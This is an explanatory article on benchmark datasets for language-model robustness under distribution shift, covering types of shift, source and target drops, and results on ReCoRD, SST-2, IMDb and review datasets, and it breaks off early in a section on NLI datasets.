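# Benchmark datasets for language-model robustness: sentiment, natural language inference and reading comprehension under distribution shift

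## What distribution shift is and how a loss of robustness is measured

In natural language processing, a benchmark dataset is a collection of texts paired with correct answers, which researchers use to train and compare language models. A robustness benchmark tests a model on text that differs from its training data. For example, a model trained to classify critics' one-line verdicts on films might be tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers. The difference between the training data and the test data is called a distribution shift. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from another source.

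Models often score lower on out-of-distribution data. The drop may reflect a lack of robustness, as researchers commonly assume, but it may also occur because the new test is harder or because its makers followed a different convention about which answers count as correct.

### Tasks and models

Most of the datasets belong to one of three tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model classifies the opinion in a text as good or bad. For example, "A tedious film with one decent joke" is negative. In natural language inference (NLI), the model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premise "A woman is playing the violin in the street" entails "A woman is making music", contradicts "The woman is asleep" and leaves open "The woman needs money". In extractive reading comprehension, the model answers a question by selecting a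 span of words from a given passage. If the passage is "The bridge opened in 1932, after eight years of work" and the question is "When did the bridge open?", the correct span is "1932".

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the answers in a training set. Researchers then score the model on a test set kept out of training. Since about 2018, most models have been pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned, which means trained further on labelled examples of one task.

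A bag-of-words model counts the words in a text and ignores their order. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text word by word, keeping a running summary. BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) are Transformers, networks that relate every word in a passage to every other. Both learned language by filling in hidden words, but RoBERTa learned from more text. Large language models such as GPT-4 are much bigger networks that continue a text, so a user can give them a task in a written prompt, with or without a few worked examples, instead of fine-tuning them. Many of the original results on these datasets are for BERT and RoBERTa, so they describe the models of that period.

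### What can change between two datasets

Write x for an input text and y for its label. A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution, which factors into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor describes which texts turn up and how often. The second is the rule that connects texts to answers. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, identify this second factor with the task itself. Current surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sort shifts by the part that changes:

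- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same.
- **Label shift:** the label frequencies P(y) change, while the texts typical of each label, P(x | y), stay the same.
- **Concept shift:** the rule P(y | x) itself changes.

Under covariate shift, the input texts differ from those in the training data, but by definition the correct answer for any given text stays the same. A wrong answer is therefore a failure to generalize.

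In concept shift, the opposite case, training and test data give contradictory labels to the same input. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. They point out that it is unclear what good generalization would mean in such cases. A model trained on software reviews that labels the mascara review negative has applied its rule correctly. One remedy is to state the kind of product in each input, which makes the two reviews different inputs and turns the shift into a covariate shift.

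Label shift falls between these two. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, used medical diagnosis as their motivation. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak changes how common a disease is without changing its symptoms. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the disease given the symptoms still changes. The same can happen with sentiment. Suppose the phrase "quite an experience" occurs in 2% of positive reviews and 1% of negative ones. In a collection with equal numbers of each, two thirds of the reviews containing the phrase are positive. In a collection where four reviews in five are negative, only one third are. The best guess for a review containing the phrase changes from positive to negative, even though the phrase is just as common within each class as before.

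A change in label frequencies alters the rule linking texts to labels only for texts that could have more than one label. Theorists call the assumption that every text has exactly one possible label deterministic labelling. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) criticises earlier theory for relying on this assumption, since real labels contain noise and depend on factors that the input does not show. In language data, disagreement among annotators is one source of this noise.

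Terminology varies between papers. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y | x), which most of the other work cited here calls "concept shift".

Actual pairs of datasets rarely fit one definition. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics have found either one alone insufficient for common problems. The paper analyses a type of shift that combines the two. Language researchers often don't check which type of shift they have, and Hupkes and colleagues use a separate category, "assumed shift", for studies that assume a shift without checking it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, add that the way test data is made can break the covariate assumption. An automatic edit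 to a sentence may change the label a human reader would give it, and a dataset builder who balances the classes to remove a shortcut also changes P(y).

Label frequencies can have a large effect. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, divided a set of questions about Wikipedia passages into six subject areas. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage. When 20% of the questions in every area were unanswerable, the worst drop for a RoBERTa Large model moving from one area to another was 6.0 points. When the share varied between 5% and 40%, as in the original data, the worst drop was 13.7 points. The average drop changed little, from 0.3 to 0.5 points, because moves to areas with fewer of these harder questions offset moves to areas with more.

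### Answering and abstaining

All of this assumes that the shifted text still has a right answer, which some inputs lack. For example, a sentiment classifier may receive the caption "Two dogs run across a field", which is neither a positive nor a negative review. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore divided robustness into two abilities. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means answering correctly on shifted inputs that still have a right answer under the task. OOD detection means recognising that an input does not belong to the task, so that the system can abstain or hand over to a fallback.

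Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, make a related distinction between semantic features, which correlate strongly with the label, and background features such as style, which do not depend on it. Moving from IMDb film reviews to GoodReads book reviews is mainly a background shift, since both collections contain favourable and unfavourable opinions in different wording. The appearance of a class that was absent from training is a semantic shift. They note that both shifts can occur together, and they classify each case by the more prominent one.

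Generalization and detection need different scores. Accuracy works for generalization, but a caption with no sentiment has no correct label. Detection studies instead measure whether a model is less confident on text from outside the task than on text that belongs to it. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by classifying long film reviews correctly while confidently labelling a caption about dogs as positive or negative.

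### The 2020 benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues built the benchmark that made many of the dataset pairings still in use standard. To test generalization, they chose seven datasets and created shifts in two ways. When a dataset had metadata, such as the type of restaurant reviewed, they used it to split the dataset into groups, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. When two datasets covered the same task but came from different sources, they trained on one and tested on the other.

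| Dataset | Content and task | Where the shift lies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Short critics' reviews and full-length viewers' reviews of films; sentiment | Between the two datasets | Accuracy |
| Yelp | Restaurant reviews; sentiment | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food | Accuracy |
| Amazon | Product reviews; rating from 1 to 5 stars | Five clothing categories, music, films | Accuracy |
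| STS-B | Sentence pairs; similarity of meaning | Two news sources, two caption sources | Pearson correlation |
| ReCoRD | News articles; filling in a missing name | CNN and Daily Mail | Exact match |
| MNLI | Sentence pairs; NLI | Telephone calls, letters, face-to-face talk | Accuracy |

How a shift is created affects what can be concluded from a result. Splitting one dataset by metadata keeps the collection procedure and labelling instructions fixed, so topic and style account for most of the difference. Pairing separate datasets changes many things at once. SST-2 and IMDb, for example, differ in text length, authorship and how they were assembled, so a fall in score does not show which difference caused it. Calderon and colleagues later restricted their benchmark to changes of topic because separate datasets may follow different annotation guidelines.

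To test detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews from SST-2 and then gave them text from five unrelated datasets that were not used in training: 20 Newsgroups (internet discussion posts), the English halves of the translation datasets WMT16 and Multi30K, and the NLI datasets RTE and SNLI, with each premise and hypothesis joined into one text.

They compared thirteen models, from bag-of-words to RoBERTa, and tuned each one only on ID data, so no model could adapt to the new source. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) treats this condition as part of what robustness to distribution shift usually means in the field, and distinguishes it from domain adaptation, where a model may learn from the target data. Pretrained Transformers generally lost less than the older models under shift. They were also better at detection, though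 still far from reliable.

### Source drop and target drop

Wang and colleagues define robustness as performance on a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. A score of 75% on such a test is hard to interpret alone, so researchers usually compare it with the model's own in-distribution (ID) score. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, still lists the difference between the two scores as a standard metric and treats a 20% loss of accuracy on an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset as a sign of poor generalization.

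Calderon and colleagues argue that this comparison leaves out a necessary number. Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source, ST the score of that same model on the target, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Then:

- source drop = SS − ST
- target drop = TT − ST

The source drop compares one model on two tests. The target drop compares two models on one test, so the difficulty of the test cancels out. The two quantities differ by SS − TT, the gap between the two ID scores:

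source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

In their illustration, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two other domains, B and C. The source drop is 15 points in both cases. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so the target drop there is 5 points. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, so the target drop there is −5. The usual measure, the source drop, therefore records a 15-point loss on C even though the model trained on A does better there than the model trained on C.

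When a model moves from a hard domain to an easy one, its score can also rise but fall short of what a model trained on the easy domain would reach. The source drop is then negative and the target drop positive, so anyone who looks only at the source drop misses the problem. Calderon and colleagues call this the "unobserved" scenario, and it was common in their experiments.

### A worked example: ReCoRD

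Scores on the news dataset *ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrate the calculation. The dataset was built from CNN and Daily Mail articles to test reading comprehension that requires common sense. Each passage consists of an article's opening paragraphs and the editors' bullet points, and each query is a sentence from later in the same article with one name removed. In one example, the passage describes a lawsuit alleging that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from the song "Taurus", and the missing name in the query is that of the song with portions that sound almost identical to "Stairway to Heaven". A reader has to infer this similarity from the allegation of copying, because it is not stated in the passage.

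Each query sentence had to share no three-word sequence with its passage, which rules out simple matching and gave 770,000 queries. A strong reading model of the time was run on all of them, and the 68% it answered correctly were discarded. Crowdworkers attempted the rest. A training query was kept if one person answered it correctly and a test query if two did, which left 120,730 queries. The main score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer apart from punctuation and articles. Humans scored 91.3 and the best model in the original paper scored 45.4. Model scores are low partly because the filtering had already removed queries that such models can answer.

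Hendrycks and colleagues split ReCoRD by news outlet. The table gives their exact-match scores and both drops, which are computed from those scores. Each pair of drops lists the move from CNN to Daily Mail first, then the move from Daily Mail to CNN.

| Model | CNN → CNN | CNN → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → Daily Mail | Daily Mail → CNN | Source drops | Target drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document QA | 39.0 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 9.3 / −6.1 | 1.1 / 2.1 |
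| DistilBERT | 45.0 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 10.2 / −7.2 | 1.9 / 1.1 |
| BERT Base | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 6.5 / −3.6 | 1.5 / 1.4 |
| BERT Large | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 7.4 / −4.3 | 1.4 / 1.7 |
| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 | −0.7 / 0.0 | 0.8 / −1.5 |

After training on CNN, BERT Base scores 53.2 on CNN and 46.7 on the Daily Mail, a source drop of 6.5 points that would normally count as a moderate failure of robustness. After training on the Daily Mail, it scores 48.2 on the Daily Mail and 51.8 on CNN, a gain of 3.6 points. The target drops, which measure the effect of training on the other outlet, are 1.5 points on the Daily Mail and 1.4 on CNN. The remaining 5 points of the 6.5-point source drop are the difference between the two ID scores, because the Daily Mail queries are harder for this model whichever outlet it trained on.

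Hendrycks and colleagues listed ReCoRD among the datasets with a noticeable OOD drop, but noted beside the scores that performance follows the test set and that the two halves probably differ in difficulty. The difference depends on the model as well as the text. It is 5 or more points for the four weaker models, while RoBERTa does slightly better on the Daily Mail than on CNN. A target drop of 1.5 points is small enough that chance variation between training runs could account for part of it.

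Even the ID condition in ReCoRD contains some shift. All the training articles come from an older, publicly downloadable collection, while about 70% of the development and test queries were drawn from newly collected articles to prevent cheating.

Other parts of the same benchmark show a real loss. STS-B asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, and its score is a correlation, here multiplied by 100. An LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on image captions and 38.3 on video captions, while the same type of model trained on video captions scored 85.9 on them. The source drop is 37.4 and the target drop 47.6, so the model trained on image captions did much worse on video captions even though they were the easier test. The shift hardly affected RoBERTa, which scored 94.2 on image captions and 94.3 on video captions after training on image captions, compared with 94.9 on video captions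 for a RoBERTa trained on them.

### How often difficulty explains the drop

Other datasets show the same pattern as ReCoRD. Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts across seven tasks and 21 models. For fine-tuned NLI models, the gap between the ID scores on the source and target domains accounted for 83% of the variance in source drops and 6% of the variance in target drops. For sentiment the figures were 34% and 8%, which suggests that more of the source drop came from the shift itself than in NLI. They also found that a model's score on a new domain usually rises with the ID score of models trained on that domain. In NLI the rank correlation between these scores was 0.82, while the correlation between a model's score on the new domain and its ID score on its own training domain was −0.28.

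These findings are mathematically connected. If every domain serves equally often as source and as target, SS and TT have the same mean and the same variance, and it follows that

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 · [Cov(ST, TT) − Cov(ST, SS)]

The source drop is the noisier measure exactly when scores follow the target domain more closely than the source domain. If a benchmark tests every pair of domains in both directions, the average source drop equals the average target drop and is safe to report. For BERT Base on ReCoRD, both averages are 1.45 points. The average source drop is unsafe to report if a benchmark tests only shifts to harder data, as challenge sets usually do because researchers build them to be difficult.

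Measuring the target drop requires labelled training data from the target. A company deploying a model usually lacks such data, and many datasets provide only a test set. The drop also depends on the quality of the two training sets. If one source supplies ten times as many examples as the other, the comparison partly measures the effect of quantity. Calderon and colleagues avoided this by giving all the domains within a task the same number of training examples. A small target drop does not prove that a model performs the task as intended, because two collections made by the same procedure can contain the same shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label without being part of the task. A model that relies on the shortcut will then do equally well on both collections, whichever one it trained on.

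## Sentiment: SST-2, IMDb and other review datasets

SST-2 contains single sentences from critics' film reviews, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by the public, all labelled positive or negative. Hendrycks and colleagues paired them to test whether a model stays accurate when the style and vocabulary change but the subject and labels stay the same. A model should do well on both if it recognises a favourable opinion of a film and not just the phrasing of one group of writers.

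### Critics' sentences and viewers' reviews

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built the treebank to study how the sentiment of a sentence depends on its parts, and described it in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They started from 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. An earlier release had labeled each excerpt with the overall verdict of its review, but Socher and colleagues collected new labels. A parser divided the excerpts into 11,855 sentences and 215,154 phrases, and three crowdworkers rated each phrase on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order, so the rest of the sentence could not influence them.

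Many of the sentences looked neutral to the readers who labeled them, although each came from a review with a definite verdict. A sentence such as "The story follows two brothers across Texas" can appear in a positive or a negative review. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and leaves out the neutral sentences, about 20% of the total. It has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

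Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) labelled the IMDb reviews in *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* using the reviewers' own scores. Reviews that give a film 4 out of 10 or less are negative, and those that give it 7 or more are positive. The dataset excludes reviews with scores in between, so Stanford's download page describes the rest as "highly polar". It has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each label. No film has more than 30 reviews or appears in both the training and test sets, so a model gains little by memorising that a certain character's name goes with good reviews.

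The table lists the differences between the two datasets. The average lengths come from *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose figure for SST covers a version that includes neutral sentences.

| | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of text | One sentence from a review | A whole review |
| Average length | About 19 words | About 230 words |
| Writer | Professional critic | Member of the public |
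| Style | Pithy | Discursive |
| Source of the label | Readers who saw only that text | The writer's own score |
| Texts left out | Those that readers found neutral | Those with middling scores |
| Training examples | 6,920 | 25,000 |

The shift between SST-2 and IMDb is not a pure covariate shift, because their labels come from different sources. SST-2 labels reflect the sentiment a reader perceives, while IMDb labels reflect what the writer intended. These can disagree, especially when a sentence is read out of context. The disagreement is probably small, because both datasets leave out the middle of the scale, where it is most likely.

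### Scores in both directions

Hendrycks and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and tested it on both. The table shows the accuracies of seven of their models and the drops calculated from those accuracies. Each pair of drops lists the move from SST-2 to IMDb first. Word2vec and GloVe are ready-made sets of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. A ConvNet (convolutional network) detects informative short sequences of words.

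| Model | SST-2 → SST-2 | SST-2 → IMDb | IMDb → IMDb | IMDb → SST-2 | Source drops | Target drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 6.7 / 7.6 | 12.0 / 2.3 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 4.3 / 8.0 | 10.0 / 2.3 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 | 9.5 / 26.2 | 11.9 / 23.8 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.9 | 5.3 / 11.4 | 9.2 / 7.5 |
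| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 4.4 / 4.2 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 5.3 / 4.3 | 4.6 / 5.0 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 1.5 / 4.6 |

BERT Base's results are the easiest to interpret. Its two in-distribution scores are almost identical, at 91.9 and 91.8, so a difference in difficulty cannot explain its loss of about 4 points in each direction. But on ReCoRD, most of the same model's drop came from the test being harder.

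RoBERTa transfers better from critics' sentences to viewers' reviews than the other way. The target drop is 1.5 in the first direction and 4.6 in the second, so a RoBERTa trained on critics' sentences does nearly as well on viewers' reviews as one trained on those reviews. The source drops of 2.8 and 3.3 make the two directions look about equally hard because SST-2 is the easier test for RoBERTa.

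For the bag-of-words model the imbalance runs the other way, with target drops of 12.0 on IMDb and 2.3 on SST-2. Long reviews are easier for a model that only counts words. As Socher and colleagues note, it can rely on a few strong words like "awesome", and a long review offers more chances to find one. Word order matters more in a single sentence. When they negated 21 positive sentences, a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs reversed its prediction on only 4, while their own network, which combined words according to grammatical structure, did so on 15.

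The amount of training text also affects these target drops. At the average lengths above, IMDb's training set contains about 5.8 million words and SST-2's sentences about 130,000. Adding the labelled phrases to SST-2 gives more examples but no new words. Many of the words in IMDb are therefore missing from SST-2's training data, which may explain part of the 12-point drop for a bag-of-words model trained on SST-2. When SST-2 is the target, the extra text in IMDb may compensate for its unsuitable style and make the target drop look small.

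Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pretrained Transformers lose less under distribution shift than older models. The target drops on IMDb support this, at 1.5 to 4.6 points for BERT and RoBERTa and 9.2 to 12.0 for the other models in the table. On SST-2 the comparison is less clear, because the bag-of-words model and the ConvNet each lose 2.3 points, about half as much as RoBERTa. After training on IMDb, RoBERTa still scores 8 points more than the ConvNet on critics' sentences. But the gap is about 10 points when both are trained on SST-2, so RoBERTa's advantage reflects better sentiment classification in general as well as any resistance to the shift. Averaged over both directions, the drop is 3.1 points for RoBERTa, 4.3 for BERT Base, 6.2 for the ConvNet and 7.2 for the bag-of-words model, which supports the original conclusion.

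The LSTM with word2vec has the largest fall in the table, from 89.9 on IMDb to 63.7 on SST-2, where guessing would give about 50. Test difficulty explains very little of this 26.2-point fall, since the target drop is 23.8 points. The result is not typical of LSTMs, as one with GloVe vectors scored 79.9 on SST-2. A ConvNet with word2vec scored 83.0. The published table gives one score per model and no measure of variation between training runs, so the LSTM's low score could be partly due to chance.

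These results also show that models with similar in-distribution scores can differ much more under distribution shift. The ConvNet, the LSTM with GloVe and BERT Base score 91.0, 91.3 and 91.8 on IMDb, but 83.0, 79.9 and 87.6 on SST-2.

### Length as a cause of the drop

The drop in accuracy from SST-2 to IMDb could come from the length of the reviews and have little to do with who wrote them. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found some evidence for this in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*. They trained BERT models of several sizes on samples of SST-2 and compared models with equal SST-2 accuracy, so that they would not mistake a generally better model for a more robust one. Larger models improved on SST-2 but not on IMDb, where their accuracy stayed the same, so at any given SST-2 accuracy they did worse on IMDb.

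Liu and colleagues attribute this to length. A model trained on single sentences has to handle whole paragraphs on IMDb, and making the model larger does not help with that. When they trained on IMDb instead, larger models were on average more robust on other review datasets, so size does not generally harm robustness in sentiment analysis. The explanation fits the scores but is still an inference, because authorship and style change along with length. A direct test would shorten the IMDb reviews, or extract single sentences from them, and measure how much of the drop disappears.

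After training on SST-2, RoBERTa scored 92.8 on IMDb, within 1.5 points of a RoBERTa trained on full reviews, which limits how much length can matter. Any difficulty that long texts cause for BERT is mostly absent in RoBERTa, a similar network pretrained on more data.

### Restaurants and shop products

Splitting one collection by subject produces milder shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on Yelp reviews of one cuisine and tested them on another, covering all twelve ordered pairs of the four cuisines. RoBERTa lost 0.9 points on average and at most 2.2. In several cases a model scored higher on the new cuisine. BERT Base, trained on reviews of American restaurants, scored 90.8 on those and 92.0 on reviews of Japanese ones. The bag-of-words model lost 2.5 points on average and at most 7.6, when moving from Italian to Chinese food. People praise and criticise restaurants in much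 the same terms whatever the cuisine, so changing the cuisine mostly alters words that have little to do with whether a review is positive.

The Amazon split covers a wider range of products, from clothing to music and films. Hendrycks and colleagues took 50,000 reviews from each category and trained BERT Base to predict the number of stars. Accuracy held up between closely related categories, such as men's, women's and baby clothing, but fell sharply from baby clothing to music, the most extreme shift. They remark that a shift this large is closer to domain adaptation.

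The task is also stricter than the others, because predicting four stars for a five-star review counts as an error. The boundary between four and five stars depends partly on custom. If buyers of baby clothes give five stars to anything that fits, while music fans reserve them for favourites, a model could identify a reviewer's enthusiasm correctly and still predict the wrong rating. Some of the loss in accuracy would then be due to concept shift.

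Calderon and colleagues made a broader comparison with equal amounts of training data, using reviews of airlines and of five categories of Amazon products. RoBERTa Large averaged 95.8 within a category and 92.8 across categories. This drop of 3.0 is about the same as RoBERTa's average drop between SST-2 and IMDb, although the scores are not strictly comparable because Calderon and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy. Some drops were much larger than the average, with a worst source drop of 13.9 points and a worst target drop of 19.8. In most of the other tasks they studied, the worst source drop exceeded the worst target drop. The reverse was true for sentiment, so reporting only source drops would have understated the worst case.

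### The similarity objection

Yuan and colleagues argue that SST-2 and IMDb are too alike to test robustness. Both contain film reviews, and they score 84.62 out of 100 on one measure of semantic similarity, the third highest of the 21 pairs compared, after Yelp and DynaSent (88.99) and two sets of Amazon reviews (86.02). DynaSent is a collection of difficult sentences, some written to fool a model. Yuan and colleagues allow only one dataset from each kind of source in their own benchmark, BOSS.

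They calculated the similarity in three steps. First, a model called SimCSE converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. They then averaged all the embeddings in a dataset to obtain its centroid. Finally, they took the cosine of the angle between two centroids a and b:

similarity = 100 · (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 100 when the two centroids point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

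Averaging removes all information about how the texts in a dataset vary. Suppose half the reviews in one collection discuss only acting and half only plot, while every review in another discusses both. The two centroids could nearly coincide even though no review in one collection resembles any in the other. The calculation also uses no labels, so it cannot detect a change in how labels depend on the texts. The score probably reflects mainly subject matter, since two datasets whose texts differ twelvefold in length score 84.62.

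Yuan and colleagues' own results show that the measure predicts accuracy poorly. They trained T5-large, a Transformer that produces its answers as text, on Amazon reviews and tested it on all seven datasets.

| Test set | Similarity to Amazon | Classes in the test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 3 | 90.94 |
| DSC (Amazon products) | 86.02 | 2 | 95.63 |
| DynaSent | 57.30 | 3 | 47.38 |
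| Yelp | 49.22 | 3 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | 36.67 | 2 | 92.69 |
| SST | 33.70 | 3 | 75.16 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.74 | 3 | 49.90 |

Across the six out-of-distribution sets, the rank correlation between similarity and accuracy is only 0.37. Yelp and DynaSent are the most similar pair, yet the model's accuracy differs by 42 points between them. It differs by 17.5 points between IMDb and SST, which are supposedly almost interchangeable.

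Another measure of distance does better when the datasets are labelled in the same way. Calderon and colleagues compared how often words occur in each of their review categories. For fine-tuned sentiment models, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. So differences between texts do predict losses in sentiment analysis, at least when the datasets have similar conventions and the comparison controls for test difficulty.

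The objection is more serious for strong models. RoBERTa loses only about 3 points between SST-2 and IMDb, which leaves little room to show that a new method improves robustness. Yuan and colleagues make a related complaint about IMDb, because their model trained on Amazon reviews scores higher on IMDb than on Amazon. But that comparison depends on the number of classes in each test.

### The neutral class

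IMDb and DSC have two classes, positive and negative, while the other five datasets in the table also have a neutral class. The Amazon model scores above its in-distribution accuracy on both two-class datasets and below it on all the other out-of-distribution datasets. It was trained on neutral reviews as well, so it can predict "neutral" on IMDb, where that label is always wrong. But IMDb also has none of the middling reviews that are hard to classify. Because the two tasks differ, the rise in accuracy from 90.94 on Amazon to 92.69 on IMDb is weak evidence that the shift is harmless.

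For SST, the neutral class could explain the whole gap. The three-class test set has 1,067 sentences, of which 389 are neutral, since Socher and colleagues' test set shrinks from 2,210 to 1,821 sentences when they remove that class. An accuracy of 75.16% means about 802 correct answers. If the model classified the 678 positive and negative sentences as accurately as it classified IMDb's reviews, it would get about 628 of them right, leaving 174 correct answers among the 389 neutral sentences, or 45%. But the same overall score is possible with an accuracy anywhere from 61% to 100% on the positive and negative sentences, so only separate scores for each class could show whether the neutral class explains the gap.

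For DynaSent, by contrast, the neutral class can account for at most about half of the 45-point drop in accuracy from IMDb, assuming the three classes are equally common in the test set. The model's overall accuracy is 47.38%. Even if it misclassified every neutral sentence, its accuracy on the positive and negative ones would be only 71.1%, which is 21.6 points below its accuracy on IMDb. The rest of the drop must have another cause, such as the deliberate selection of sentences that models find difficult.

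A neutral class does not always lower the score. The Amazon model reaches 89.25 on Yelp, which also has one. Yuan and colleagues kept only Amazon and Yelp reviews with one, three or five stars, so "neutral" in both datasets means a three-star review, which often mixes praise and complaint. In SST it means that readers placed a sentence in the middle of a slider, often because it expressed no opinion. "Fine acting, dreadful script" and "The film is set in Lisbon" are both neutral, but a model trained on three-star reviews has mostly seen examples like the first. The drop on SST may therefore be partly due to concept shift, because "neutral" has a different meaning there. Better generalization from Amazon reviews would not necessarily correct this, because those reviews don't show which sentences SST's readers consider neutral.

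### A 2026 study with SST-2

Researchers still train on SST-2 and test on other review collections, often to study small models that need little compute. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) examined knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger teacher model. They trained on subsets of SST-2 and used only two-class sentiment tests, which avoids the problem of the neutral label. The table shows accuracy after standard distillation and its standard deviation across repeated training runs. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT, and Qwen2.5 is a family of large language models, of which the table includes a version with half a billion parameters.

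| Student | SST-2 | Yelp | Customer reviews of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | 92.73 ± 0.19 | 91.39 ± 0.19 | 87.29 ± 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.46 ± 0.54 | 84.69 ± 3.11 | 74.57 ± 10.66 |

How much a student model loses on other review datasets depends on the model as well as the task. The DeBERTa student loses only 1.3 points on Yelp, which Kannangara and Dutta cite when they describe sentiment analysis as "inherently context-invariant", in contrast to tasks where models depend heavily on shortcuts. The Qwen student scores slightly higher than DeBERTa on SST-2 but loses 8.8 points on Yelp and 18.9 on customer reviews.

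They also tested a new training method, which adds paraphrases of each example and gives more weight to examples whose paraphrases all get the same answer from the teacher. It barely changed DeBERTa's accuracy, adding 0.03 points on Yelp and 0.29 on customer reviews. Qwen's accuracy rose from 74.57 to 77.80 on customer reviews and fell from 84.69 to 83.64 on Yelp. The gain on customer reviews could easily be chance, because the standard deviation there was 10.66 points under ordinary distillation. The clearer change is that the new method reduced this standard deviation to 2.29.

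In another experiment with this method, student models trained on SST-2 scored about 89 on tweets from SemEval and about 90 on sentences from financial news. The Amazon-trained T5-large had scored 49.90 on SemEval tweets with the neutral class included. The two studies used different models, training data and editions of SemEval, so the 39-point difference does not measure the effect of the neutral class. The SST-2 result does show that a model trained on reviews can score well on tweets.

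Kannangara and Dutta did not train a student on customer reviews, so their source drops of 5.4 points for DeBERTa and 18.9 for Qwen cannot be compared with target drops. Difficult or badly labelled reviews are unlikely to have caused most of Qwen's loss, because the DeBERTa student scored 87.29 on the same test.

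## Natural language inference: SNLI, MNLI and RTE across genres and datasets

In most large datasets for natural language inference (NLI), a paid worker receives a label and writes a sentence to fit it, whereas researchers label film reviews that people have already written for their own reasons. The best-known NLI datasets are SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), which uses image captions, and MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which uses ten kinds of text. Workers wrote both under similar instructions, so the same habits of phrasing can appear in the training data and in the supposedly unfamiliar test data. RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is older and much smaller.

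### How the sentence pairs came about

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents SNLI, whose premises are captions of Flickr photographs. About 2,500 crowdworkers read the captions without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote a new one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs. SNLI has 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. Four more workers labelled each pair in a subset of about a tenth of the data, including the whole test set. The final label needs at least three of the five votes. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and researchers leave out the 2% that had no majority.

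The captions also made contradiction easier to define. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Hardly anything counts as a contradiction if readers never assume a shared event, but if they always do, a sentence about a judge's appointment contradicts one about somebody's lunch. In SNLI both sentences describe one photograph, so workers could assume a shared scene. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes the resulting convention as a local closed-world assumption that the premise mentions everyone and everything important in the scene. All five workers therefore agreed that a race car starting up in front of a crowd contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road", although both things could happen on the same day.

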